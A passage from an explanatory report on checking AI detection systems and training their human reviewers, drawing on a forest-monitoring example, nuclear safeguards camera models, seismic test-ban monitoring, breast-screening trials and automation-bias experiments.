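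A checker can be much less useful than it appears if it makes the same errors as the model that wrote the reports. Suppose the agency's reports contain 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and the checker rejects 80 per cent of wrong claims and 5 per cent of correct ones. It accepts 855 correct claims and 20 wrong ones, so about 2 per cent of the accepted claims are wrong. Now suppose the checker makes the same mistake as the first model on half of the wrong claims and catches 80 per cent of the rest. It then accepts 60 wrong claims, so nearly 7 per cent of the accepted claims are wrong.

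Two models can share errors because they learned from similar data or because they receive the same misleading input. The opinion piece that Head Topics summarises warns that US agencies will probably rely on the same underlying models and overlapping sources, so their assessments could agree without being independent. The concern is reasonable, though the piece offers no measurements. In the case of the Chinese ship, a second chatbot given the same manifest and intercepted signals might well have reached the same conclusion. A phone call to the port where the ship loaded its cargo would have been better evidence, because it wouldn't have depended on those records.

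To measure how much a checker helps, the auditor can mix mistakes by the first model that people have confirmed with correct claims, and count how many of each the checker accepts. Mistakes that the auditor invents may be too easy to catch. A checker could reject every obviously false report and still accept a fish pond as a pit, which is the kind of mistake the first model makes.

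## Organising expert review

Whatever a checking model finds, a person still has to decide whether an alert justifies a drone flight or a report is fit to send. At the forest agency, interpreters trained to read satellite images review each output before anyone acts on it. These reviewers cost money and make mistakes, so the agency has to plan their work as carefully as it tests the system.

### Which cases to review

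Checking all 100,000 tiles at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours a month, the full-time work of about 22 people. Checking only the 1,178 alerts would take 39 hours, but reviewers would not find the 20 missed pits.

Adding a random sample of 2,000 silent tiles brings the total to about 106 hours. A sample of that size will usually contain no missed pits, but over several months it could reveal a sharp rise in the miss rate. Interpreters would find more missed pits by opening the highest-scoring silent tiles, but the agency should keep those results out of its estimate of the miss rate.

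Reviewing every case makes sense when a miss would have very serious consequences and there are enough trained people. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how two radiologists in German breast screening independently read each mammogram, although most show no sign of cancer. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish study that tested whether software could remove low-risk scans before anyone reads them, using stored scans from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 healthy women. The researchers concluded that software could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found. An agency that wants to discard cases without expert review should first run the same kind of test on its own records.

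### Blind review or AI answer first

In blind review, the interpreter judges the image before seeing the AI's answer. The agency then has two separate opinions and can spend extra time on images where they differ. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests running AI in parallel with expert analysis as an independent second assessment.

Blind review takes longer because the interpreter has no on-screen cues about where to look. It is also easy to get wrong, because an interpreter who receives only alerts knows that the system flagged them all, even if the software hides the scores. Shuffling the 2,000 silent tiles in with the alerts solves this.

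Showing the AI's answer first is quicker and may draw attention to a pit that the interpreter would have overlooked. The drawback is automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments on how often reviewers catch AI errors. As a compromise, interpreters can record their own answer, see the AI's, and then change theirs if they want to. The log keeps their first and final answers, so the auditor can count how often interpreters abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. If this takes too long for every tile, the agency can do it for a random tenth of them.

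AI assistance doesn't always make reviewing a case faster. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast imaging, cites an experiment in which radiologists took about two and a half minutes per case with or without AI, though their sensitivity rose from 83 to 86 per cent with it. The agency should time its interpreters in a pilot and plan staffing from the results. If 3,000 alerts arrive in a month when staff have time to review 1,178 at two minutes each, reviewing them all would leave 47 seconds per alert. The agency should therefore decide beforehand which alerts can wait, and label those as unreviewed.

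### Who may reject an alert

Letting one interpreter reject alerts could save the agency nothing. If an interpreter rejects 90 per cent of the 998 false alerts but also 10 per cent of the 180 correct ones, the agency saves 898 flights, worth about €180,000, but leaves 18 pits open for another month, which costs €180,000. The results are much better if two interpreters look at each alert.

| Rule | Readings | False alerts rejected | Pits rejected | Net saving before pay |
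|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interpreter decides | 1,178 | 898 | 18 | About €0 |
| Two interpreters must both reject | 2,356 | 808 | 2 | €144,000 |
| A third settles disagreements | 2,568 | 970 | 5 | €144,000 |

Here the third interpreter adds 212 readings but saves no money. If a miss cost more, the agency should fly whenever either of the first two interpreters wants to. The third would be worth having if a miss cost less. The figures in the table also depend on interpreters making their mistakes independently. If they all reject the same 18 pits, a second opinion saves nothing.

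Breast screening has long used two readers. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading to keep sensitivity high, but that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists. In Germany, difficult cases may go to a consensus conference or an arbitrator.

Interpreters also need to know how sure they must be before rejecting an alert. Under the agency's 2 per cent threshold for sending a drone, they should reject an alert only when they are at least 98 per cent sure that it is false. An interpreter who doesn't know this figure may well reject everything that is probably a pond. Interpreters should also be able to answer "can't tell", which should lead to a flight or a new image.

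A rejected alert stays in the log with the interpreter's name and reason. A manager may overrule a rejection but has to sign for it. The agency should also send drones to 50 randomly chosen rejected tiles each month, for €10,000, to check whether interpreters are rejecting real pits. One objection should be enough to stop an irreversible action, and going ahead should require two people to agree. The EU's two-person rule for some biometric matches is based on the same idea.

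### What the reviewer needs to see

Interpreters need the original image at full resolution, including the ground around the tile, in case the tile's edge has cut a pit in half, as happened in the miss traced earlier.

Reviewers also need earlier images, because a brown patch that was there five years ago is less likely to be a new pit. Parada and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares satellite images from two dates to find changes at nuclear sites, then checks those changes against what the state has declared. Other sensors help when the image is poor. For example, radar works through cloud. The reviewers' screen should also show the date of each image and when someone last checked each record.

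The review screen should also show the audit's results. It should replace each alert's raw score with the share of checked alerts in that score range that contained a pit. A short list of the model's known weaknesses is useful if it includes how often each error occurs, because an interpreter who reads only that the model mistakes ponds for pits may start rejecting flooded pits.

### Camera footage in nuclear safeguards

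Nuclear inspectors already use AI to decide which events they look at. Inspectors from Euratom, which checks civil nuclear material in the EU, and from the IAEA visit nuclear sites regularly, and cameras record what happens between visits. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), Euratom's inspectors have had to go through thousands of hours of this footage to confirm that operators use the material as declared and divert none of it.

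Older software helped by picking out images in which something moved or the scene changed. VideoZoom, a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, condenses the footage into summary images and arranges them in chronological order so that an inspector can zoom in on anything odd. But a motion detector can't distinguish a moving fuel container from a cleaner walking past.

Deep learning can sort events by what they show. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) proposed adding it to the IAEA's review software. Their model for detecting the heavy casks that hold spent reactor fuel scored 92.9 per cent on mean average precision, which combines precision and sensitivity over all thresholds. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reports the same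 score for a model trained on about 1,900 images and tested on 475 randomly chosen ones. Test images from a fixed camera may be nearly identical to the training images, so the score could overstate how well the model would work at a new site.

By 2024 the IAEA had a system that followed casks of spent fuel from the cooling pond to dry storage at plants with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. Cameras send images to the IAEA's servers, where the model runs automatically, and the review software flags the events the model finds. The software can also fill in a report template with a list of predefined activities, which inspectors then interpret. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's accuracy in tests as far superior to that of motion detection. However, an inspector who starts from a filled-in template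 sees the AI's answer first, and the predefined list has no entry for an unforeseen activity.

The European Commission's newer tool, the Next Generation Model Trainer, lets inspectors train the models themselves. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) train a separate model for each camera and area of interest, because sites differ widely and labelled footage is scarce. A large vision model already trained on other images extracts features from each image, and a small classifier then classifies the image as relevant or not. To reduce labelling, the tool uses active learning, in which the software selects the images whose labels would most improve the model, and label propagation, which copies a label to similar images.

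The Joint Research Centre says the tool's first training is quick and uses little data, but a long period of testing and validation with the inspectors follows. It reports that the tool can reduce the number of events needing close manual review over a six-month period from 700 to 11.

### Were the other 689 events safe to discard?

According to the Joint Research Centre's article, the tool still spots "everything that matters", but the article gives no miss rate and describes no check of the discarded events. An auditor would therefore ask whether, in the validation campaign that Casado-Coscolla and colleagues carried out at the inspectorates, inspectors reviewed the discarded events without knowing the model's output.

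The article also promises "full human oversight", but inspectors who look at 11 events oversee only those 11. The IAEA's 2025 workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, states that AI outputs still need human validation and that AI can't replace inspectors. Decisions to discard events are also outputs, and they are the ones most likely to go unvalidated.

Even a full check of one period would leave some doubt. If inspectors reviewed all 689 discarded events and found nothing relevant, the upper bound on the share of discarded events that are relevant would be 3 divided by 689, or about 0.4 per cent. That is three missed events in a similar six months, which could be a substantial share of the relevant events, since at most 11 were found. Ten periods without a miss would lower the bound to about one missed event every three periods. But each camera has its own model,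 so results from one camera are weak evidence about another.

Operators tell the inspectorate when they move fuel, so an easier test is to check whether each declared movement is among the flagged events. Someone diverting material would probably avoid the usual cask, route and hour, so inspectors could also stage a few odd movements with the operator's help, using empty containers, and see whether the model flags them. They should also find out how the original 700 events were selected. If the events came from a motion detector, any movement it failed to detect is missing from the 689 as well.

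Continuous sampling would take little time. At an assumed two minutes an event, reviewing all 700 events would take 23 hours, and reviewing only the 11 the model kept would take 22 minutes. Adding a random tenth of the discarded events brings the total to 2 hours 40 minutes, which still saves 89 per cent of the time. That sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including any particular missed event, but an operator who doesn't know which events inspectors will open can't rely on a missed event going unreviewed.

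### Seismic events and the nuclear test ban

The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) routinely has analysts check its software's results and look for what the software missed. It had 293 certified monitoring stations at the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Software at its data centre in Vienna groups signals from different stations into a list of events, nearly all of them natural. Analysts review this list before they issue the official bulletin. They correct wave arrival times, add signals the software overlooked, separate events it merged, and delete events that never happened.

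Then they scan the recordings for events that the list left out. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, found that scanning adds about 17 per cent of the events in the final bulletin, which a review of the automatic list alone would miss. Most of these events are below magnitude 4, but they matter because North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, measured only 4.1.

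Unlike the older software, the machine-learning tool NET-VISA groups signals by working out which set of events would most probably have produced them, given how each station usually behaves. It learns how stations behave from events that analysts have already reviewed. The CTBTO introduced the tool cautiously, and since January 2018 analysts have first reviewed the old software's list and then looked at the extra events that NET-VISA proposes.

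An early test showed that human review had been missing events too. NET-VISA proposed 116 more events for three days that analysts had already reviewed. The analysts accepted 42 of them, including six that met the stricter criteria for the official bulletin. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues later compared a 1,200-day period after the tool's introduction with two earlier periods of the same length. Analysts recorded 4.6 per cent more events after the introduction, or about seven more a day. More frequent earthquakes are unlikely to explain the increase, because the old software's list of events grew slightly shorter over the same time.

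In a direct comparison from July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's list contained 86 per cent of the events in the official bulletin and the old software's list contained 70 per cent. Over half of the entries on each list did not reach the bulletin, some because they were false and others because too few stations had recorded them. NET-VISA therefore misses fewer events but saves analysts little of the work of rejecting entries. In 2025 the member states' working group on verification approved its list as the new starting point for review. The approved version is trained on a longer period of past data. In a test described in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, this raised its overlap with the analysts' records only from 77 to 78 per cent. The test's combined error score counts a missed event as about ten times as bad as a false one.

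These comparisons mostly treat the analysts' own records as the truth, which hides any events that both they and the software missed. The switch will make this worse, because once analysts start from NET-VISA's list, their bulletin will agree with it more closely even if the software is no better. The CTBTO will need an outside reference, such as the events that other seismologists have located to within 5 kilometres. It used such events in a test on 2013 data, and NET-VISA found more of them than either the old software or the analysts did.

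NET-VISA may also be less reliable for the weapons tests that the treaty covers, because it treats an event as more likely where earthquakes are common, and a state could test a weapon where they are rare. The location of North Korea's 2013 test lowered its score by 12.7 points, which made no difference because the total was still 821.5. A much smaller explosion recorded by only a few stations would have far less evidence to outweigh the same deduction.

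### The MASAI trial

None of these figures comes from an experiment that randomly assigned cases to different kinds of review, but breast screening has one, the Swedish MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Scans scoring up to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, as The ASCO Post reports, so the radiologists did not read the scans independently of the AI.

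*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the scans went to a single reader. That is an average of 1.1 readings a scan instead of two, a cut of 45 per cent, which is close to the 44 per cent measured in the trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the radiologists with AI support nevertheless found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

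The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. They are screening's closest measure of missed cancers, although some may have grown since the scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases and 93. The ratio is 0.88 (95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher, so the AI-supported design narrowly passed. AusDoc's headline goes too far, because the data are compatible with a real increase of up to 18 per cent.

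Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, and little from the 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been caught at the next screening or never have caused harm. Harmless cancers are less likely to explain the whole gain, because it was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest, non-invasive kind.

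MASAI can't show whether the scores or the highlighting helped more, because the AI group had both. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection was at least as good (a ratio of 1.04). The same trial also tested AI as a third reader whose results the radiologists didn't see. A high AI score sent a scan to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and this found more cancers than ordinary double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Both blind and AI-first designs can evidently work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the trials, because they addressed different questions.

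### How far the trial carries over

Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that MASAI tested one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0. Its developers had used over 200,000 mammograms to train and test it, whereas the safeguards models start with little data from a single camera. People may also try to disguise what the safeguards models are meant to detect, which does not happen with tumours.

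A more important difference is that a radiologist looked at every scan in the trial, including those with the lowest scores. The results therefore support moving readers from low-risk cases to high-risk ones, but not discarding 98 per cent of events unseen. The researchers could also count missed cancers, because these tend to be found within a couple of years, when patients fall ill or return for screening. But if a camera model discards the only images of someone removing nuclear fuel, the inspectorate may never learn of the removal.

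The forest agency can assign interpreters according to risk in the same way. Half of its alerts score below 0.70, and only 4 per cent of those contain a pit. Suppose the agency rejects an alert only when a second interpreter agrees. At the error rates used above, this rule gains about €11,000 a month on the lower-scoring half and about €134,000 a month on the upper half, where a rejection is much more likely to miss a real pit. Each half takes about 20 hours of the second interpreter's time. If the agency can pay for a second reading of only one half, it should choose the alerts that score 0.70 or more.

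## Testing and training the human reviewers

The staffing figures for the forest were based on the assumption that an interpreter rejects 90 per cent of false alerts and only 10 per cent of real pits. The agency has to measure those rates, because the interpreters' mistakes add to the system's.

Suppose a test shows that interpreters reject 80 per cent of the 998 false alerts and 10 per cent of the 180 correct ones. About 200 false alerts and 162 correct ones remain. Precision rises from 15 to 45 per cent, but sensitivity falls from 90 to 81 per cent. The general rules are:

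combined sensitivity = system's sensitivity × share of correct alerts that reviewers accept

combined false alert rate = system's false alert rate × share of false alerts that reviewers accept

The agency requires a sensitivity of at least 80 per cent, and interpreters who rejected 12 per cent of the correct alerts would bring it below that minimum. Costs can also rise even when precision improves, since the 798 flights saved are worth about €20,000 less than the damage from the 18 rejected pits.

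As with the processing stages, multiplying the rates works only if the reviewers' rates are measured on the alerts that reach them. Rates from a general test of image reading will usually look better, because images that confuse the system often confuse people too, and because people check less carefully once a machine has given an answer. This second effect, called automation bias, can lead a reviewer to accept a false alert or skip an image that the system did not flag.

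### Letters and cooling towers

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues measured automation bias with two search tasks at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear research centre (*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, 2022). In the first, people looked for a letter T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars, all grey on a cloudy grey background. In the second, they looked for the curved cooling towers of power stations in photographs that might instead show windmills or smokestacks. The researchers marked the images with boxes presented as a computer model's findings, but placed the boxes themselves to control how often they were wrong and in what way.

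People judged 79 per cent of the letter images correctly without boxes. They did better with boxes, even when the boxes were right on only half the images. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes the letter task more fully and reports scores of 80 per cent without boxes, 87 per cent with boxes that were right half the time, and 97 per cent with boxes that were right 95 per cent of the time.

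Gastelum and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for a reasonably good model and not delay its release for small gains. That advice suits searches in which targets are common. In their experiment, 72 of every 120 images contained a T, and the model that was right half the time correctly marked 32 of them. In the forest, a system that was wrong on half of all tiles would raise about 50,000 false alerts a month.

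The more accurate boxes also made people less likely to notice the remaining errors.

| Boxes right | People's overall accuracy | False boxes they rejected | Unmarked Ts they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 80% | – | 74% |
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

A false box is easy to check because the person only has to look at the letter inside it. To find a T that has no box, they have to search the whole image, and many evidently assumed that no box meant no T. They found fewer of the unmarked Ts than people who worked without boxes. Gastelum and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold low enough to produce more false alerts and fewer misses. The forest agency can lower its threshold only until it reaches its limit of 1,500 alerts a month.

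The bottom row of the table is based on only four images of each error type per person. In a later experiment where every error was a missing box, people found 48 per cent of the unmarked Ts when the boxes were right 70 per cent of the time and 37 per cent when they were right 90 per cent of the time. That decline wasn't statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that misses are harder to catch than false alerts, because that gap appeared throughout the experiments.

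Most of the participants were online workers, who earned $2 for the letter task and had little reason to try hard, so professionals may well be more careful. But the simulated boxes made the task easier in one respect, because the researchers matched the images so that the unmarked Ts were no harder to see than the marked ones. A real model tends to miss faint or half-hidden targets, which people are also more likely to miss.

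For the cooling towers, Gastelum and colleagues compared online workers with nuclear specialists from Sandia, using boxes that were right 80 per cent of the time. The online workers did worse with a wrong box than with no box, but the specialists did not, and correct boxes still helped them. The study included only "a small number" of specialists, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on them.

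Knowledge of the subject probably explains much of the difference. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that false boxes reduced accuracy in the cooling-tower task, but in the letter task did so only when the boxes were most accurate overall. Anyone can tell a T from an L by looking closely, but someone who doesn't know what a cooling tower looks like can't identify one that way. An experienced inspector facing unfamiliar equipment may have the same problem. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends testing people on the task they will actually do.

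### Face matches that fool people too

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested people on mistakes made by real software, which tends to err on particular kinds of image. They ran passport-style photographs through four commercial face-recognition algorithms, picked out pairs of different people whom an algorithm had scored as alike, and grouped the pairs by security setting. The thresholds for the lowest group would wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and those for the highest group between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

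For each algorithm and setting, the researchers took the three pairs with the highest scores. They asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge 12 pairs each, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. The volunteers had no time limit and didn't know what the algorithm had decided. They wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches at the lowest setting and 21 per cent at the highest. The paper's discussion section says that detection rates "dropped by more than half", but in the results wrong acceptances more than doubled, while detection fell from about 92 to 79 per cent.

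The volunteers also recognised only 67 per cent of the true matches. If interpreters accepted only that share of correct alerts, the forest system's sensitivity would fall from 90 to 60 per cent. The true matches in the study were deliberately hard, and the volunteers may have leaned towards answering "different" because most of the pairs did show different people. Still, the share of errors reviewers catch means little unless we also know how many correct outputs they reject.

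A measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. At the highest setting, z is 0.44 for 67 per cent and −0.81 for 21 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 1.25. Using unrounded data, Edakoth and colleagues report 1.24 at this setting, 1.70 at the middle setting and 1.81 at the lowest. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The forest interpreters, who accept 90 per cent of real pits and 20 per cent of false alerts, have a d′ of about 2.1.

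The measure d′ separates skill from caution. Suppose one interpreter accepts 50 per cent of real pits and 5 per cent of false alerts, and another accepts 84 and 26 per cent. Both have a d′ of about 1.6, so they distinguish pits from ponds equally well, but the first demands much more evidence before saying "pit". Because missing a pit is much worse than flying a drone unnecessarily, the agency should tell the first interpreter to accept more doubtful alerts. Another course on recognising pits wouldn't correct the interpreter's excessive caution.

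Stricter settings leave harder errors because they filter out the easy ones. Two strangers with only a slight resemblance fail a strict threshold, so the only false matches left are near-doubles, who also look alike to people. Strict settings still lead to fewer accepted errors overall. In a million comparisons of different people, a threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000 lets through 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who erred at the rates in the study would accept about 90 of them. A threshold of one in 100,000 lets through ten, and reviewers would accept about two. However, reviewers at the strict setting should place less trust in their own impression that two photographs show the same person.

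d′ also differed between algorithms of similar accuracy. At the highest setting, it ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm to 1.44 for another. The reported figures imply that reviewers wrongly accepted about 29 per cent of the first algorithm's false matches and 17 per cent of the second's. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms rely on features similar to those people use, so their mistakes also convince people. An algorithm that relies on other features may confuse two faces that reviewers can easily tell apart.

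That explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because each figure comes from only three pairs of faces. Having about 200 people judge the same three pairs gives a good estimate of how hard those pairs are to judge, but not of how hard the algorithm's errors are in general. One pair of unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the gap. An agency choosing between two systems could run a better test by giving its interpreters 100 false alerts from each. If they reject 90 per cent from one system and 70 per cent from the other, the second would cause about 200 more wasted flights a month, costing €40,000.

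The forest's 998 false alerts were filtered in a similar way, since they are the tiles, out of 99,800 empty ones, that the system scored as most like pits. Some of the 180 correct alerts are for faint pits that barely passed the threshold. If interpreters reject only 60 per cent of the false alerts and 20 per cent of the correct ones, about 399 false alerts and 144 correct ones remain. Precision is then 27 per cent and sensitivity 72 per cent. A test on ordinary ponds and obvious pits might have led the agency to expect 45 and 81 per cent.

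### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads even highly trained radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

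| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right after wrong advice. The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so part of the drop may come from losing useful help. The product was fictional, and radiologists might soon stop trusting a real tool that was wrong on 30 per cent of cases. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to a hospital, and is even less likely to carry over to a forest agency.

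The result seems to conflict with Sandia's, where wrong boxes didn't mislead the specialists. One likely reason is that a cooling tower is either there or not, while rating suspicion means choosing between neighbouring grades, and a suggestion can easily change that choice. The forest alerts include both kinds of case. An experienced interpreter will probably dismiss an alert on a car park whatever its score, but may defer to the system on a brown, waterlogged patch under thin cloud.

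A small study of brain scans found an even sharper difference between novices and experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported a bulge, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of scans as unremarkable, down from 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

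Warning people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from deferring to it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice despite such a warning. It also notes that no comparable experiment has given wrong suggestions to people doing live ultrasound scans. None of the experiments described here tested professional interpreters of satellite images, so the forest agency has to find out how far its own staff defer to the system.

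### What training can do

A trained interpreter can use evidence that the system may not. A mining pit usually has a track leading to it and heaps of soil beside it, and an interpreter who knows the district may remember that a farmer dug a pond there last year. When comparing faces, people can use scars, marks and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. This extra evidence helps most where the system and the interpreter would otherwise make the same mistake.

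Face examiners learn to distrust their first impression and compare faces feature by feature, whereas most people judge a face as a whole. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which trained examiners were more accurate than untrained people, though how much training helps depends on the method. Just telling inexperienced reviewers to look at particular features can improve their results. But many organisations use staff without formal training, or don't give them time for a full comparison. The study didn't test trained examiners, who would probably have caught more than 80 per cent of its hardest false matches.

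American image analysts can earn certificates through the GEOINT Professional Certification programme, which had 11 accredited certifications when NGA announced the 25,000th certificate (NGA, 2025). The agency has also set up a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training, or GREAT, which it says is for everyone who codes or uses AI for geospatial intelligence. The course teaches people to assess risk and responsibility, and NGA adapts the material to developers or users. NGA held pilot classes in April and May 2024, and it asks everyone who takes the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly.

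Anna Rubinstein, NGA's first chief of responsible AI, said in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly* that staff need to understand "where it's going to succeed and where it's going to fail". That is the right aim, but the public descriptions of the training give no test scores for graduates. A pledge may encourage people to take errors seriously, but it doesn't help them spot hidden objects, such as a truck under a tree. Certificates can show an auditor that interpreters have learned to a common standard, but not how often they catch a particular model's errors, especially if the model has changed since the examination.

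The wording of instructions can affect how many of a model's misses reviewers catch. In one experiment, Matzen and colleagues told one group to watch for Ts that the boxes had missed. They told a second group that its most important job was to identify correctly every image without a T, whatever the model showed, and a third only that all images mattered equally. When the boxes were right 80 per cent of the time, the three groups found 31, 36 and 20 per cent of the unmarked Ts, respectively. At 70 per cent accuracy, they found 30, 51 and 28 per cent.

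According to the researchers, the second group searched the images without boxes because confirming that an image was empty had become their task. The forest agency could likewise ask interpreters to sign off each sampled silent tile as empty, instead of reminding them that the system sometimes misses pits. But even the best of these groups overlooked about half of the unmarked Ts.

Practice needs feedback, which the participants at Sandia didn't get. The agency could give a new interpreter 200 old tiles that drones have checked, and show the correct answer after each judgement. The tiles should include many of the system's errors, in roughly the mix that occurs at work. Before the exercise, the trainer can ask how many of 100 alerts contain a pit. The answer is 15, and an interpreter who says 80 is likely to trust the alerts too much. Among people using the half-right boxes, those who overestimated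 the boxes' accuracy judged 67 per cent of the wrongly marked images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for those who estimated it accurately. The cause could run the other way, since noticing more errors may lead people to a more accurate estimate.

Training can also make reviewers too distrustful of the system. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls the rejection of useful machine advice "algorithmic aversion". An interpreter who has just spent a day looking at the system's worst mistakes may start rejecting real pits. The test after the course therefore has to include correct alerts as well as false ones, and tiles that the interpreter didn't see in training.

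### Seeding the daily work with known cases

An examination shows what interpreters can do when they are concentrating. To find out what they do during routine work, the agency can use seeded test items, which are cases with known answers placed among the real ones. The agency needs four kinds of these items.

| What the tile contains | What the system shows | What a wrong answer means |
|---|---|---|
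| A pit | Alert | The interpreter rejects real pits |
| A pond or other look-alike | Alert | The interpreter accepts false alerts |
| A pit | No alert | The interpreter doesn't search silent tiles well enough |
| Nothing | No alert | The interpreter sees pits that aren't there |

The best seeds are real outputs that a drone has since checked, including the system's own errors. A fake pit pasted into a picture of a forest may be too easy to spot. Reviewers should not receive tiles they have already judged. The seeds should also appear on the screen reviewers normally use, because presentation alone can change decisions. Matzen (*When Does Seeing Become Believing?*, 2022) reports that people were more likely to evacuate in a hypothetical wildfire when the screen showed the risk as a grid of icons than when it showed the same risk in numbers.

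Someone outside the review team keeps the list of seeds and removes them from the results before anyone launches a drone. This person also checks that no seed has delayed a real alert. Interpreters should know that the agency uses seeds but not which tiles are seeds.

Sixty seeded alerts a month, half of them with pits, would take the interpreters about two hours in total at two minutes each. If three interpreters share them equally, each sees ten pits and ten look-alikes a month. If one interpreter accepts 18 of 20 seeded pits over two months, the acceptance rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 70 to 97 per cent. That interval is too wide to show whether this interpreter is better or worse than a colleague. The team sees 90 seeded pits in three months, so the agency will know the team's error rate long before it can rank individuals.

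To measure automation bias, the agency has to compare the answers interpreters give with and without seeing the system's output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with trainee radiologists, counted a response as biased if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion instead of the correct answer. That rule is easy to apply, but it includes mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI. Suppose one group of interpreters looks for 40 pits that the system missed, without seeing its output, and finds 28. A second group sees the same tiles marked "no alert" and finds 18. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the marking appears to make interpreters miss more pits, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

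If the agency has too few interpreters for two groups, the same people can judge the tiles twice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used this design with radiologists, who read the scans without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. The break gives people time to forget the images.

The log can also record why an interpreter changed an answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted its judgment over their own. When trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An interpreter who becomes more certain without seeing anything new hasn't independently checked the AI's answer.

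Review times can also help identify careless checks. At Sandia, people who wrongly accepted a false box had usually decided faster than people who rejected one, which suggests that they hadn't looked properly. There was no such difference for the unmarked Ts. People searched for them but often missed them, so a long review time doesn't prove that a tile with no box is empty.

### Whether a test measures normal work

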